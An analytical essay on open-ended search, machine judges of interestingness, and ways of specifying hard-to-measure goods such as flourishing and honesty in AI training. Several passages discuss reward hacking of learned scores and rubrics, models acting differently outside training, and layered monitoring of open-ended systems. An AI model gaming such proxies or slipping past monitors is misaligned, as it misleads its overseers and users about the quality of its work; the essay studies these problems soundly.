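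Someone also has to choose the behaviour description. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley described each robot by where it stopped, and the goal was a place to stop. That is a helpful hint, even though the algorithm didn't know which place was the goal. They tested several alternatives on the hard maze:

- Recording 200 positions along each robot's route, instead of only the last, made no significant difference.
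- Dividing the maze into 16 squares, and treating all robots that stopped in the same square as identical, roughly tripled the number of robots needed, to about 117,000.
- Describing each robot only by its distance from the goal reduced the successes to 11 out of 40. Robots in opposite corners of the maze could be equally far from the goal, so the algorithm treated them as the same and missed important stepping stones.

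The description can evidently be quite crude if it distinguishes behaviours that differ in important ways. For a robot in a maze, we know which differences are important. A book recommender could describe books by subject, difficulty or cover colour, but if it used cover colour, it would do very well by recommending only thrillers with covers of different colours. Choosing a suitable description for finding books worth having read brings back much of the difficulty of specifying a reward for them.

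Novelty search also works best when there are few possible behaviours. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could score as novel by wandering into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs and searching for the goal solved it in 2, which isn't a significant difference. Most goods that are hard to specify are more like the open maze, because there are so many ways to do something new. Anyone can write a new sum or rearrange the words of a novel, and almost all of the results are worthless. Lehman and Stanley recognise that even a robot that keeps finding new places to stop soon becomes uninteresting to watch.

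### The Riemann hypothesis

Fixed objectives have also led to some ambitious results. Mathematicians had been trying since 1859 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four computer checks of the proof, all completed without errors.

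This was a clearly fixed objective, so the proof counts against any claim that great results can't be planned. A defender of stepping stones can reply that earlier mathematics supplied them. The objective had existed for 167 years, but the proof came only after mathematicians had developed many other ideas, often for other reasons. Rubinstein's guide lists the published results the proof uses, and Claude had learned from the mathematical literature before it started.

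The reply is partly right. In 1860, nobody could have proved the hypothesis by trying harder, and a search that kept only results resembling a proof would have discarded much of what was needed. But some of the stepping stones did resemble the goal. The new argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov used for a version of the Riemann hypothesis in a different setting. Mathematicians had explored that setting partly because they cared about the original hypothesis, so having a fixed objective helped produce that stepping stone.

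The proof also shows a limit to the third step of the argument. Mathematicians who want to prove a theorem try easier versions, follow analogies and keep lemmas that look unlike the theorem but may be useful later. A program that follows a simple score for closeness can't do this, but an agent that understands the problem can, without changing its goal. Stepping stones are therefore a serious problem when a program follows an objective blindly, but less of one when a capable agent pursues it with judgement.

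The reply could also become impossible to test, because anyone can find earlier stepping stones after a success. Cases where people supplied few or none are more informative. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 from the rules alone, and its only objective was to win. It played against itself, so its opponent was always about as good as it was, and each improvement became a stepping stone to the next without anyone having to design them.

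A computer can check whether somebody has won a chess game or whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, but it has no comparable test for friendship or life-changing books. A model trained largely by gradient descent has produced a proof that was important work at a frontier of knowledge, which weakens the stronger worry about fractured representations. The model's internal representations could still be fractured, but evidently that didn't prevent it from doing this work.

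### Agents that choose their own goals

In all these examples, a designer supplied either the objective or the behaviour description. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) asks how an agent could generate its own objectives, as people do. In his model, an agent chooses a goal, such as reaching a particular place, and gives itself a reward of 1 for being there and 0 otherwise. It then learns to reach the goal by ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent chooses its goals using a higher-level rule, called a *subjective function*, that depends on its own current state.

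If the agent chose whichever goal offered the highest return, it would pick the nearest easy one again and again. Gershman's rule uses *prediction errors* instead. Write V(s) for the return the agent can actually expect from situation s, and V̂(s) for its current estimate. The prediction error at each step is

δ = reward + γ × V̂(next situation) − V̂(current situation)

This is positive when things go better than the agent expected. Gershman proposes that the agent choose the goal with the largest expected sum of future prediction errors, discounted by γ. If the estimates stay fixed while we add up the errors, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

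expected prediction error = V(s) − V̂(s)

Suppose a reader is two steps from being able to read Homer in Greek, and γ is 0.9. The true value of her position is 0.9² = 0.81, but she lacks confidence and estimates it at 0.3. She expects to estimate it at 0.5 after the first step and 1 at the goal. The first prediction error is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.15, and the second is 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4. There is no error at the goal, because she gets the reward she expects. The discounted total is 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.51, which equals the true value minus her initial estimate, 0.81 − 0.3.

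Once she has learned how achievable the goal is, the difference falls to zero and she looks for another goal. A goal that she rightly considers hopeless also scores about zero. The rule therefore favours goals she can achieve but doesn't yet know she can. It is also hard to cheat, because an agent that made everything rewarding would soon expect rewards everywhere, and its prediction errors would disappear.

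Researchers have built related forms of curiosity into machines for decades. Some methods reward an agent for *any* large prediction error, but this can attract it to things that are merely unpredictable, or to unpleasant surprises. Others reward learning progress, a fall in the agent's errors over time, so that the agent doesn't get stuck on things it can never predict. Gershman's rule, by contrast, counts only surprises in the agent's favour.

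Some evidence suggests that people choose goals in a similar way. In one experiment that Gershman cites, children aged four and five could get a pencil from the wall by reaching or by jumping. Most of those told to fetch one took an easy pencil, but those invited to make a game of it tended to jump for a high one. Other studies find that people prefer tasks on which they are improving. These results fit several theories of curiosity, not only this one.

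Gershman says that the framework isn't yet a practical algorithm. One difficulty is that to choose a goal by V − V̂, the agent has to predict how wrong its own estimate is. If it could do that reliably, it could correct the estimate, and the difference would vanish. The agent may be able to use rougher clues, such as how quickly it has improved at similar goals.

The framework doesn't refute the reward hypothesis either. Gershman notes that we can rewrite any two-level agent as an ordinary one with a larger description of the state. He thinks the two-level version is easier to compute, because the agent can focus on one goal at a time. He also thinks it better describes experiences such as having a child, which can change what a person finds rewarding.

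An agent that always has a new goal may still have poor ones. Gershman gives examples of goals that people choose arbitrarily and then pursue with great determination, including Bruce Masters's 2014 record of visiting 46,495 pubs. Expected prediction error could lead our reader to Homer or to a record for cleaning windows, depending on which she was underestimating more.

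## Judging which novelties are worth keeping

A computer could produce new theorems forever by listing every statement that follows from a set of axioms, a method that early researchers in automated reasoning called the British Museum algorithm. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) points out that this yields almost nothing anyone would call mathematics. An open-ended search therefore needs a way to pick out the few new results that are worth keeping and building on, a quality researchers call *interestingness*. Interestingness is a useful test case for hard-to-specify goods because people leave plenty of records of what they chose to keep.

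### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define an open-ended system in terms of an observer, who sees the system's products one after another and tries to predict later ones. Write L(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are both of the following:

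- *Novel*: for any t and any later T, there is a still later product T′ for which L(t, T′) is greater than L(t, T).
- *Learnable*: seeing more products before T always helps, so L(t′, T) is less than L(t, T) whenever t′ falls between t and T.

Later products become harder to predict for an observer who stops watching, but one who keeps watching can predict each product better than she could have earlier.

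Random noise fails this test. Suppose a machine prints random digits, and we measure an observer's error as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the digit that appeared. An observer who knows that all ten digits are equally likely has an expected error of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, for every digit. Later digits are no harder to predict than the next one, so the digits aren't novel in this sense, even though every page is different. Hughes and colleagues use the example of a television that shows only noise. If somebody keeps switching it to an arbitrary new channel, each channel may be a surprise, but the earlier ones don't help to predict the next, so the sequence isn't learnable.

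Which novelties are worth keeping depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering. It isn't for a mouse, which can't learn from the designs, or for a superintelligent alien, who finds nothing new in them.

The definition has no separate term for interestingness. Hughes and colleagues treat it as part of the observer's choice of error measure, which determines which features of each product she tries to predict. A series of ever more intricate railway timetables could satisfy both conditions for an observer who chose to study it, even if it bored everyone else. The definition rules out noise, but it leaves the observer to decide what is interesting, which is the part that is hard to specify.

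Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a stream of novel and learnable products needn't make an agent better at anything. They instead measure an expected reward by its *bit-equivalent*, the smallest amount of information about the environment that would let an agent choose actions that earn at least that much. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep improving so that its average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time.

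Their results cover bandits, problems where an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward, and its choices don't change the situation. A recommender that picks one book at a time from a fixed catalogue of 1,024 fails the test because ten bits are enough to identify any book, so the bit-equivalent can never exceed ten, however much the recommender learns about the other books.

Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment has an endless list of items, from which the agent can select any finite number. The items are worth −1 on average, and only about one in six is worth more than zero. Adding unknown items usually makes the selection worse, so the agent can improve only by learning about more and more of them. If it considers only the first hundred items, it can never get past 100 bits, but if it gradually considers more, it can keep improving.

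This definition excludes the railway timetables if learning about them brings no reward. But somebody has to supply the reward, and when the good is interestingness, how to do that is the original problem.

### A language model as the judge

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, don't try to write a formula for interestingness. They argue that search exploits simple measures of novelty, for example by producing many results that differ only superficially. Instead they ask a language model, which has learned from a vast amount of text in which people describe what they find interesting or boring. Their system chooses training tasks for an agent in three steps:

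1. It measures how quickly the agent's success rate on each task is changing, and gives more weight to tasks where the change is fast.
2. It tells the language model which tasks the agent already does well, and asks which of the others people would find interesting.
3. It multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001, then picks tasks at random in proportion to their weights.

Suppose an agent is learning equally fast on ten tasks, and the model labels nine of them boring. The agent would spend 1/1.009 of its time, or about 99 per cent, on the interesting task, compared with 10 per cent without the labels.

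Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They mixed 15 interesting tasks, such as collecting wood, with 90 boring variations, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. The table gives the median of ten runs. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time.

| Basis for choosing tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned | Success rate on interesting tasks |
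|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| Learning progress and the judge | 82 | 14 | 78% |

The language model did almost as well as a perfect list of the interesting tasks. But this was an easy test of taste, because the researchers had already decided that the variations were boring, and a simple rule could have detected the numbers in them. The model also worked when the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones or the same tasks under other names, but these cases are fairly obvious too.

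In a later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), the language model also invents the tasks. It describes a task, then writes code for a simulated world and a reward function. A second judge compares the task with the most similar ones in an archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. After agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both. When an agent failed at an obstacle course, the system made one with fewer obstacles.

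In this arrangement, each reward function only has to specify one narrow task, such as crossing a bridge. The judge decides which tasks are worth learning, a judgment nobody knows how to write as a formula.

The system produced more varied tasks than versions without the archive or without the judges. It also did better on a measure of progress, but that is weaker evidence. The measure counts only tasks that a language model rates as interesting, which favours a system whose tasks a language model has already screened.

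### Picbreeder without people

The picture-breeding website Picbreeder is a harder test, because nobody decided in advance which pictures were interesting. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* describes an experiment in which vision-language models replaced the site's users. In each session, a model looked at 100 images from a shared archive and chose one to breed from, or started from scratch. It then selected parents as users had, and at the twentieth generation it published one image with a title. Other copies of the model rated the published images from 1 to 5.

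Most of the experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 2,000 sessions in each run and six runs for each setting. For comparison, the researchers had 9,758 images that people had published on the original site, with their ancestry. They measured how well each archive covered 1,824 kinds of object and how widely its images varied in appearance and in meaning, using captions written by Gemini to measure meaning. Higher numbers are better in every column.

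| Archive | Objects covered | Variety of appearance | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Every choice random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Model, standard setting | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model, a quarter of selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Model, no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| Model, memory of ten steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| Model, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |

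In the standard setting, the model kept one earlier step in memory and made every selection itself. Its images were more recognisable than those from random choices but hardly more varied, because it kept producing the same few subjects, such as foxes and fish bones. Making a quarter of the selection steps random helped to break this repetition but made the images somewhat less sharp.

Memory had a less consistent effect. With no memory, the model often published the same image repeatedly. With a memory of ten steps, several runs filled up with near-photographic soda cans seen from above. Variety recovered when the model could remember the whole session, but this may have been because the researchers also asked it to explain what was new about its image in that setting.

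The researchers created extra agents by giving the same model different personalities. With only ten, each agent tended to stay in its own part of the archive. One, looking for the dry red of terracotta clay, published many nearly identical red squares. With 1,000 personalities, the archive got the best score for variety of meaning, slightly above the human archive's. But 10 to 20 per cent of its images were noisy, mostly grey patterns that didn't look like anything, a fault that any visitor to the website would have noticed. The researchers suspect that these patterns work like adversarial images, which cause a model to recognise things that people can't see.

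People also bred one car through images of a face, an eye and a frog, while the models bred one through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the research, suggests that people are better at recognising a lucky accident, developing it and then making a larger leap. It also reports that when researchers altered the skulls' networks, a skull bred by the models changed more smoothly than one trained by gradient descent, though less cleanly than the one people bred.

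Current models may have better taste than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dates from 2025. But the newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse in the same experiment and fixated even more on perfecting particular images.

### Which theorems mathematicians single out

Mathematics allows a more precise comparison between people's judgements and a model's. According to *A Matter of Interest* (2025), language models broadly agree with people about which mathematical problems are interesting. But the models mostly fail to reproduce the spread of people's opinions, and the models' judgements correspond only weakly to the reasons people give.

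Gangloff looked at what mathematicians do instead of asking for ratings. He used Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in the computer-checkable language Lean, whose contributors single out theorems in three ways:

- *Marked*: the introduction to a file lists the theorem among its main results (3,205 theorems).
- *Listed*: the theorem appears in one of four lists, including a well-known list of 100 theorems.
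- *Named*: the documentation calls the theorem by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem (1,684 theorems).

The three groups overlap very little. For each theorem, Gangloff measured features that are available as soon as somebody has proved it, such as the length of the statement, the size of the proof and the height of the chain of earlier results beneath it. He converted each measurement to a percentile within its area of mathematics, and fitted a weighted sum:

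score = w₁ × (percentile on feature 1) + w₂ × (percentile on feature 2) + …

The accuracy in the next table is the probability that a score gives a higher rank to a theorem people singled out than to one from the same area that they didn't. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Basis for ranking | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single feature (height of the chain) | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
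| Language model that sees the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All features and the language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

When the language model could also see the proof, it did about as well as the features on marked and named theorems, and better on listed ones. Gangloff attributes its advantage on listed theorems to its knowledge of the landmark results that courses and surveys cover.

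Data on how often later theorems use a result didn't improve the predictions. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reward interesting work promptly, because it means many of the results mathematicians will single out can be recognized before anyone has used them.

Gangloff also fitted one set of weights to all three groups. For marked theorems, the shared weights have an accuracy of 0.758, compared with 0.783 for weights fitted to that group alone. Guessing would score 0.5, so the shared weights keep 91 per cent of the improvement over guessing. They keep 99 per cent for listed theorems and 98 per cent for named ones. The shared weights favour proofs that are long relative to their statements and draw on a deep chain of results from several areas. Preferences don't seem to differ between algebra, probability and the other areas, at least as far as these features can show, though individual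 authors have small, stable preferences of their own.

The agreement extends partly to other communities. In Metamath, a separate library, the shared weights predicted which theorems were on the list of 100 almost as well as weights fitted to that library (accuracy of 0.769 versus 0.778). But the shared weights ranked elementary laws with familiar names, such as the commutative law, below ordinary results.

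The method also did much worse on definitions. The features available at the time predicted a file's main definitions with an accuracy of only 0.609, compared with 0.677 for later use. Mathematicians seem to value a theorem for what it contains but a definition for what it makes possible, so a definition's worth is hard to see in advance.

### From predicting choices to maximising a score

Gangloff's score uses simple arithmetic and no understanding of the theorems, yet it matches the mathematicians' judgments in nearly four out of five comparisons. Zhang and colleagues called human notions of interestingness ineffable, but an important part of them can be specified, at least for theorems.

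An accuracy of four out of five is less impressive when interesting results are rare. Suppose a program generates 10,000 theorems, of which 100 are interesting, and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. If the scores of the interesting and uninteresting theorems follow bell curves of the same width, an accuracy of 0.783 means only about 10 of the 100 it keeps will be interesting. Adding the language model would raise this to about 13. Picking at random would yield about one, so the score would still be very useful for deciding what a mathematician should read first.

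Training a program to maximise the score is riskier. Mathlib's contributors weren't trying to score well on Gangloff's formula, so their long proofs mostly reflect real difficulty. A program rewarded for the score could get the same credit by routing a proof through other areas unnecessarily. Nearly every imperfect proxy can be gamed, and we can't infer from the score's success at predicting past choices how well it would work as a reward.

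In one of Gangloff's own tests, a language model wrote dull variants of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out, including special cases and routine generalisations. The score seemed good at picking out the originals until Gangloff noticed that it was relying on earlier text in the file, which contributors had written to lead up to them. Without that text, it ranked the original first in 33 per cent of groups, compared with 21 per cent for guessing. On kinds of variant that were missing from its training, it did little better than chance. A program that searched for high scores could easily produce many variants like these.

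Researchers have already started training models to maximise learned judgements of research ideas. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on a learned measure of impact. The trained model beat both the original and one trained by imitating examples, according to every evaluator in the study. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also used a learned judge as the reward, and three other language models compared ideas from before and after training by majority vote. When several evaluators agree, the improvement is less likely to come from exploiting a quirk of one judge. But language models may make the same mistakes, and we can't tell from their vote on a proposal whether the research would have succeeded.

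*TIGER* (2026) learns the taste of a particular researcher. Before scoring an idea for taste, it has another model rewrite the idea in neutral language, so that an attractive style affects the score less. A separate judge penalises weaknesses such as poor feasibility or incoherence. Both precautions are sensible, but they address only faults the designers anticipated.

### Creativity and control

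An open-ended system that designs drugs or trains agents could do serious harm, whereas a poor judge of theorems may only waste a mathematician's time. Designers also have less control over an open-ended system than over one with a fixed goal. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish three things that can diverge. The designer has an *ideal objective*, such as beneficial inventions. The system has *explicit incentives*, such as a reward for novelty, which the designer can only guess will lead to the ideal. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents may acquire *agent incentives* of their own.

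Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is evolution. It selected organisms for survival and reproduction, but people acquired hunger and sexual desire, and they now overeat and use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues think this gap between what evolution selected for and what people pursue has also been very valuable, because a species devoted purely to reproduction would have had little time for art or justice. An AI system might likewise go beyond its incentives in ways we would welcome, but its designers couldn't count on that.

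In one thought experiment, two societies try to invent the same technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, while in the other a central agency controls what they study and share. The first will probably discover more, but its discoveries may include better weapons.

Attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore make few firm recommendations. They suggest restarting the same search many times from a common point to see how much its results vary, and testing whether people can guide it with manageable resources.

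Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, trace part of the problem to the definition of open-endedness that Hughes and colleagues proposed. Under that definition, there is always a later product that today's observer would find harder to predict, so no safety check today can anticipate everything. They also argue that a system can't be fast, novel and safe at once. This is a plausible rule of thumb, but they don't prove it, and a system can be unpredictable without being dangerous. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that Hughes and colleagues count as open-ended, surprised human experts but could only place stones on a board.

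Learnability can help with safety. Hughes and colleagues point out that if people can no longer understand what a system produces, it has stopped being open-ended for them. Designers therefore have a practical reason, as well as a safety reason, to keep the output understandable. Sheth and colleagues suggest using a complexity budget, which could change over time, to limit how complicated the output becomes.

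Sheth and colleagues also propose keeping the search within a set distance of behaviour known to be safe, and forbidding some actions outright. Bans leave the rest of the search space open, but a distance limit could exclude useful stepping stones along with the dangers. They would also run risky experiments in simulation first, and repeat safety tests throughout a system's life, since its abilities and goals may change after it passes.

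Some critics reply that current open-ended systems are too weak to need such precautions, or that controlling them is impossible anyway. The first reply is reasonable for a program that breeds pictures, but not for one that can run laboratory experiments. The second seems too strong, since a system that nobody can steer may still be easy to confine.

People can't inspect everything a fast system produces, so Sheth and colleagues suggest oversight in layers. A monitor that takes little compute would check everything and pass doubtful cases to a more capable model or a person. This works only if the monitor can flag doubtful cases that are unlike anything in its training. Ecoffet and colleagues set the stricter task of finding as many new behaviours as possible for a robot without ever trying one that crashes it into a wall. A recommender can suggest a dull book and learn from the reader's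 complaint, but a system that designs viruses would have to identify the dangerous ones before anyone made them.

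## Describing goods in words

Researchers have let a language model decide which tasks or pictures were interesting, without having to write a formula for "interesting". Some researchers and companies want to treat friendship, honesty and a good life the same way. People would describe these goods in sentences, and a model would interpret the descriptions in each case. For the book recommender, an instruction such as "suggest books she will be glad, years from now, to have read" is easy to write, though nobody can measure today whether a book fits it.

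### Love as a practical skill

*Machine Love* is an early proposal of this kind. Lehman takes his idea of love from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who treated it as a skill that people can learn: supporting another person's growth. A machine could practise this skill without having feelings or pretending to have them. For example, a social network could help lonely people meet each other instead of offering them an artificial companion. Fromm divided the skill into four parts:

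- *Care* is active concern for the person's life and growth.
- *Responsibility* is being able and ready to respond, for instance by letting a user say that she regrets watching a video.
- *Respect* is wanting the person to grow in her own way and for her own sake.
- *Knowledge* is an understanding of the person that goes deeper than her visible behaviour.

Lehman first simulated the problem he wanted to solve. A simulated person wandered around a grid, looking for places that met five needs in the order proposed by the psychologist Abraham Maslow: bodily needs, safety, belonging, esteem and fulfilling one's potential. Some places attracted the person more than others, and some met a need faster. In one version, the more attractive places also met needs faster. In another, Lehman added places that were very attractive but met the need for belonging slowly. The person spent longer in them and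 had less time for the higher needs.

Lehman then let an algorithm redesign the places that offered belonging. When it maximised engagement, flourishing (the average number of needs met) rose at first, then fell as the grid filled with attractive places that satisfied hardly anyone. When it maximised flourishing, engagement rose too. These results follow fairly directly from how the simulation works, as he recognises.

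The simulation can measure flourishing directly, but a real company can't. Lehman therefore tested whether a language model, OpenAI's davinci-003, could judge it instead.

For care, the model read a log of the simulated person's visible actions. One log repeated a cycle of 75 minutes at work, 280 on social media and 75 eating. The model summarised the log and judged, as a thoughtful friend might, whether the person was growing and flourishing. It consistently answered no for the grid with the addictive places and yes for the supportive one. When the algorithm redesigned the grid to make a "yes" more likely, the person flourished more than in either original grid.

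For responsibility and respect, Lehman created two kinds of user who both spent hours on social media. One kind was addicted, and the other was thriving, perhaps in a community of artists. The system could get users' own accounts of their experience, and it reliably told the two kinds apart. A version with access only to the logs wrongly classified the thriving users as not flourishing.

The experiments on knowledge used diaries of romantic relationships. The model had to infer whether each partner was secure, anxious about being abandoned, or avoidant (uncomfortable with closeness). For couples with two secure partners, or with one anxious and one avoidant partner, it made no mistakes when it had at least four entries and was 95 per cent confident. It was also right 99.6 per cent of the time about whether an entry showed contempt. But when only one partner was insecure, it usually missed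 the insecurity. Lehman also simulated an app that shared these inferences with a user. Simulated users with the app learned to prefer secure partners sooner, and flourished sooner, than those without it. This result is weak evidence about real people, because Lehman had assumed that correct information would make users more self-aware.

No people took part in any of these experiments. A language model played the users in the conversations and wrote the diaries, so the tests mainly show that a model can recover a description given in another prompt. A real user may not know that a habit is making them lonelier, or may not want to admit it. Lehman says studies with people are an important next step.

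### What a thick model of value records

A written instruction can leave open what counts as following it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. A chatbot told to "be helpful" could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without answering the questions. Principles written in plain text can also include things that aren't values. When one project asked the public for principles, the results included "The AI should be fun".

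Preferences have the opposite fault, since they settle which option comes first but leave out the reasons. Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which are structured descriptions of what people care about and why. They compare the structure to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but leaves people free to choose what to say. A thick model might accept something as a value only if it meets conditions such as these:

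- The person regards it as part of living well, and not just as a means to something else.
- It comes from real situations or practices.
- It remains beneficial from several points of view, as honesty does.
- It improves on an earlier value in a way that the person can explain.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord et al., 2024) gives the most developed example. It describes a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice, leaving out those that are only means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with a close friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second consideration expresses something she values.

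On this account, "honesty" is the name of several different values. Klingefjord and colleagues write each one on a *values card*, with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person attends to:

| Card | What the person attends to |
|---|---|
| Epistemic humility | Doubts about her methods, and the line between what she knows and what she is guessing |
| Honest exchange | Wording that the other person could misunderstand, and chances for him to add what he knows |
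| Embodied authenticity | Whether she fully stands behind her words, and chances to speak openly when it feels risky |

Suppose someone asks three friends whether his novel is good. The first might warn him that she knows little about fiction, the second might ask what he was trying to do with the ending, and the third might admit that she was bored. All three prefer honesty to flattery and would accept the principle "be honest", but the cards show how their answers would differ.

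People rarely describe their values like this without help, so Klingefjord and colleagues used GPT-4 to interview them. Participants said what a chatbot should consider when it answers a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. If a participant gave a slogan, the interviewer asked what good thing the slogan protected, when the participant had lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it. The interviewer then drafted a card, which the participant could edit. 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card, including some who had started with "Abortion is murder".

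The researchers then had to decide which cards should guide the chatbot. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value's card to the second's. They called the resulting network a *moral graph* and ranked its cards with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. A card ranks highly if arrows lead to it from other highly ranked cards. If people judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, the votes for B also raise C's rank.

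Pooled judgements can form cycles, but this graph contained only one, and it was small. Edelman and colleagues report that 89 per cent of a representative sample of Americans thought both the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

This is good evidence that the interviews are practical and that people accept them. It is weaker evidence that participants agreed about wisdom, because the researchers had GPT-4 write the stories so that each change would look like a gain in wisdom. The figures also don't show that the winning cards would lead a chatbot to give the girl better advice. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Some of their larger ideas are only sketched, such as intermediaries that would pay companies according to how much they helped their customers flourish.

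### From avoiding harm to supporting flourishing

A chatbot can refuse every dangerous request and still flatter its users or make them dependent on it. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) compare current safety work to psychology during most of the twentieth century, when the field concentrated on mental illness. They consider safety work necessary but want researchers to aim at human flourishing as well. They think a good life depends on how pleasure, satisfied desires, virtue, and goods such as friendship interact, so they don't choose between them.

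Their proposals cover every stage of building a model:

- *Choosing data*: developers would add more examples of ethical reasoning and good relationships from many cultures, as well as removing toxic text.
- *Training*: developers would reward traits such as honesty and helpfulness separately. They would also use records of long relationships with users, so that a model learns when to resist a request that conflicts with the user's stated long-term goals.
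- *Memory*: a system would distinguish a user's lasting projects from her impulses.
- *Evaluation*: researchers would test how well a model reasons about moral problems, and would follow users over time to see whether they gained skills and independence.

Some of the parts already exist. The MoReBench test, for example, uses experts' criteria to grade a model's moral reasoning as well as its conclusions. But *Positive Alignment* is a research agenda and doesn't report a trial in which a model built this way left people better off. Laukkonen and colleagues note that existing tests of flourishing mostly use single questions and answers, which can't show what happens to anyone over a year.

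### Principles in commercial training

The large AI companies already publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains one of them. The Model Spec contains a few rules that users can't change, such as a ban on helping to make a bomb, and many defaults that they can change. For example, a user can ask the chatbot to insult her for fun. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. For unclear cases, the document lists considerations to balance and gives sample answers. In one sample, a user asks for a tobacco company's business plan, and the chatbot should write it without first demanding an ethical justification.

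OpenAI wants to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own, because the company would then be deciding moral questions for everyone. It also says that a more intelligent model would still need its written guidance, since intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another.

The Model Spec is mainly for human readers, while Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is mainly for Claude, the model it describes. The constitution uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Claude learned from human writing. Anthropic calls it the final authority on what Claude should be like. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the document to generate training data and rank Claude's answers, and that the new version relies more on principles and less on rigid rules.

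Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. OpenAI gives several reasons, including that training can't cover every situation and that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. The company has released tests that compare its models' behavior with the document, and it says compliance has improved over time.

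### From a sentence to a number

One way to teach a model a written principle is to score how well it follows the principle and train it to score higher. The score often comes from a *rubric*, a list of criteria that another model, the judge, checks one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the method back to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's earlier technique of training a model with a fixed set of written principles.

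Suppose a reader has told a chatbot that she would love to appreciate *Ulysses* one day, and now asks what to read on holiday. The principle is "help people grow towards aims they have chosen". The chatbot being trained writes two answers. Answer A suggests *Dubliners*, an easier book by the same author, and explains in one sentence how it would help. Answer B suggests a thriller, praises what thrillers can do for a tired mind, sets out a daily reading plan and asks which books she has enjoyed. The judge then applies a rubric:

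| Criterion | Points | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The book leads towards her aim | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The answer explains what the book could do for her | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The answer includes a reading plan | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The answer asks about her tastes | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 6 |

The average score is 5.5, so A is half a point below average and B half a point above. A common training method would make the chatbot more likely to give answers like B and less likely to give answers like A, although B ignores what the reader said she wanted.

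This procedure keeps some advantages of language. The judge reads the whole conversation, so it could give the thriller full marks if another reader had asked for help with relaxing. It can also explain each mark, and people can read the criteria and object to them. If the rubric is wrong, the company can rewrite a line instead of collecting thousands of new comparisons.

But the training update uses only the total, so the chatbot gets the same 6 points whatever the judge's reasons were. If two answers are on a par, their scores can't show it. The judge also grades the suggestion before the reader has opened the book, so the reward depends on whether *Dubliners* looks like a step towards *Ulysses* rather than on whether she ever gets to *Ulysses*.

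A principle used this way is part of a reward function. It can be much better than a count of clicks because it can take account of nearly anything in the conversation. It still has to be specifiable and safe to maximise, and the evidence on safety is mixed.

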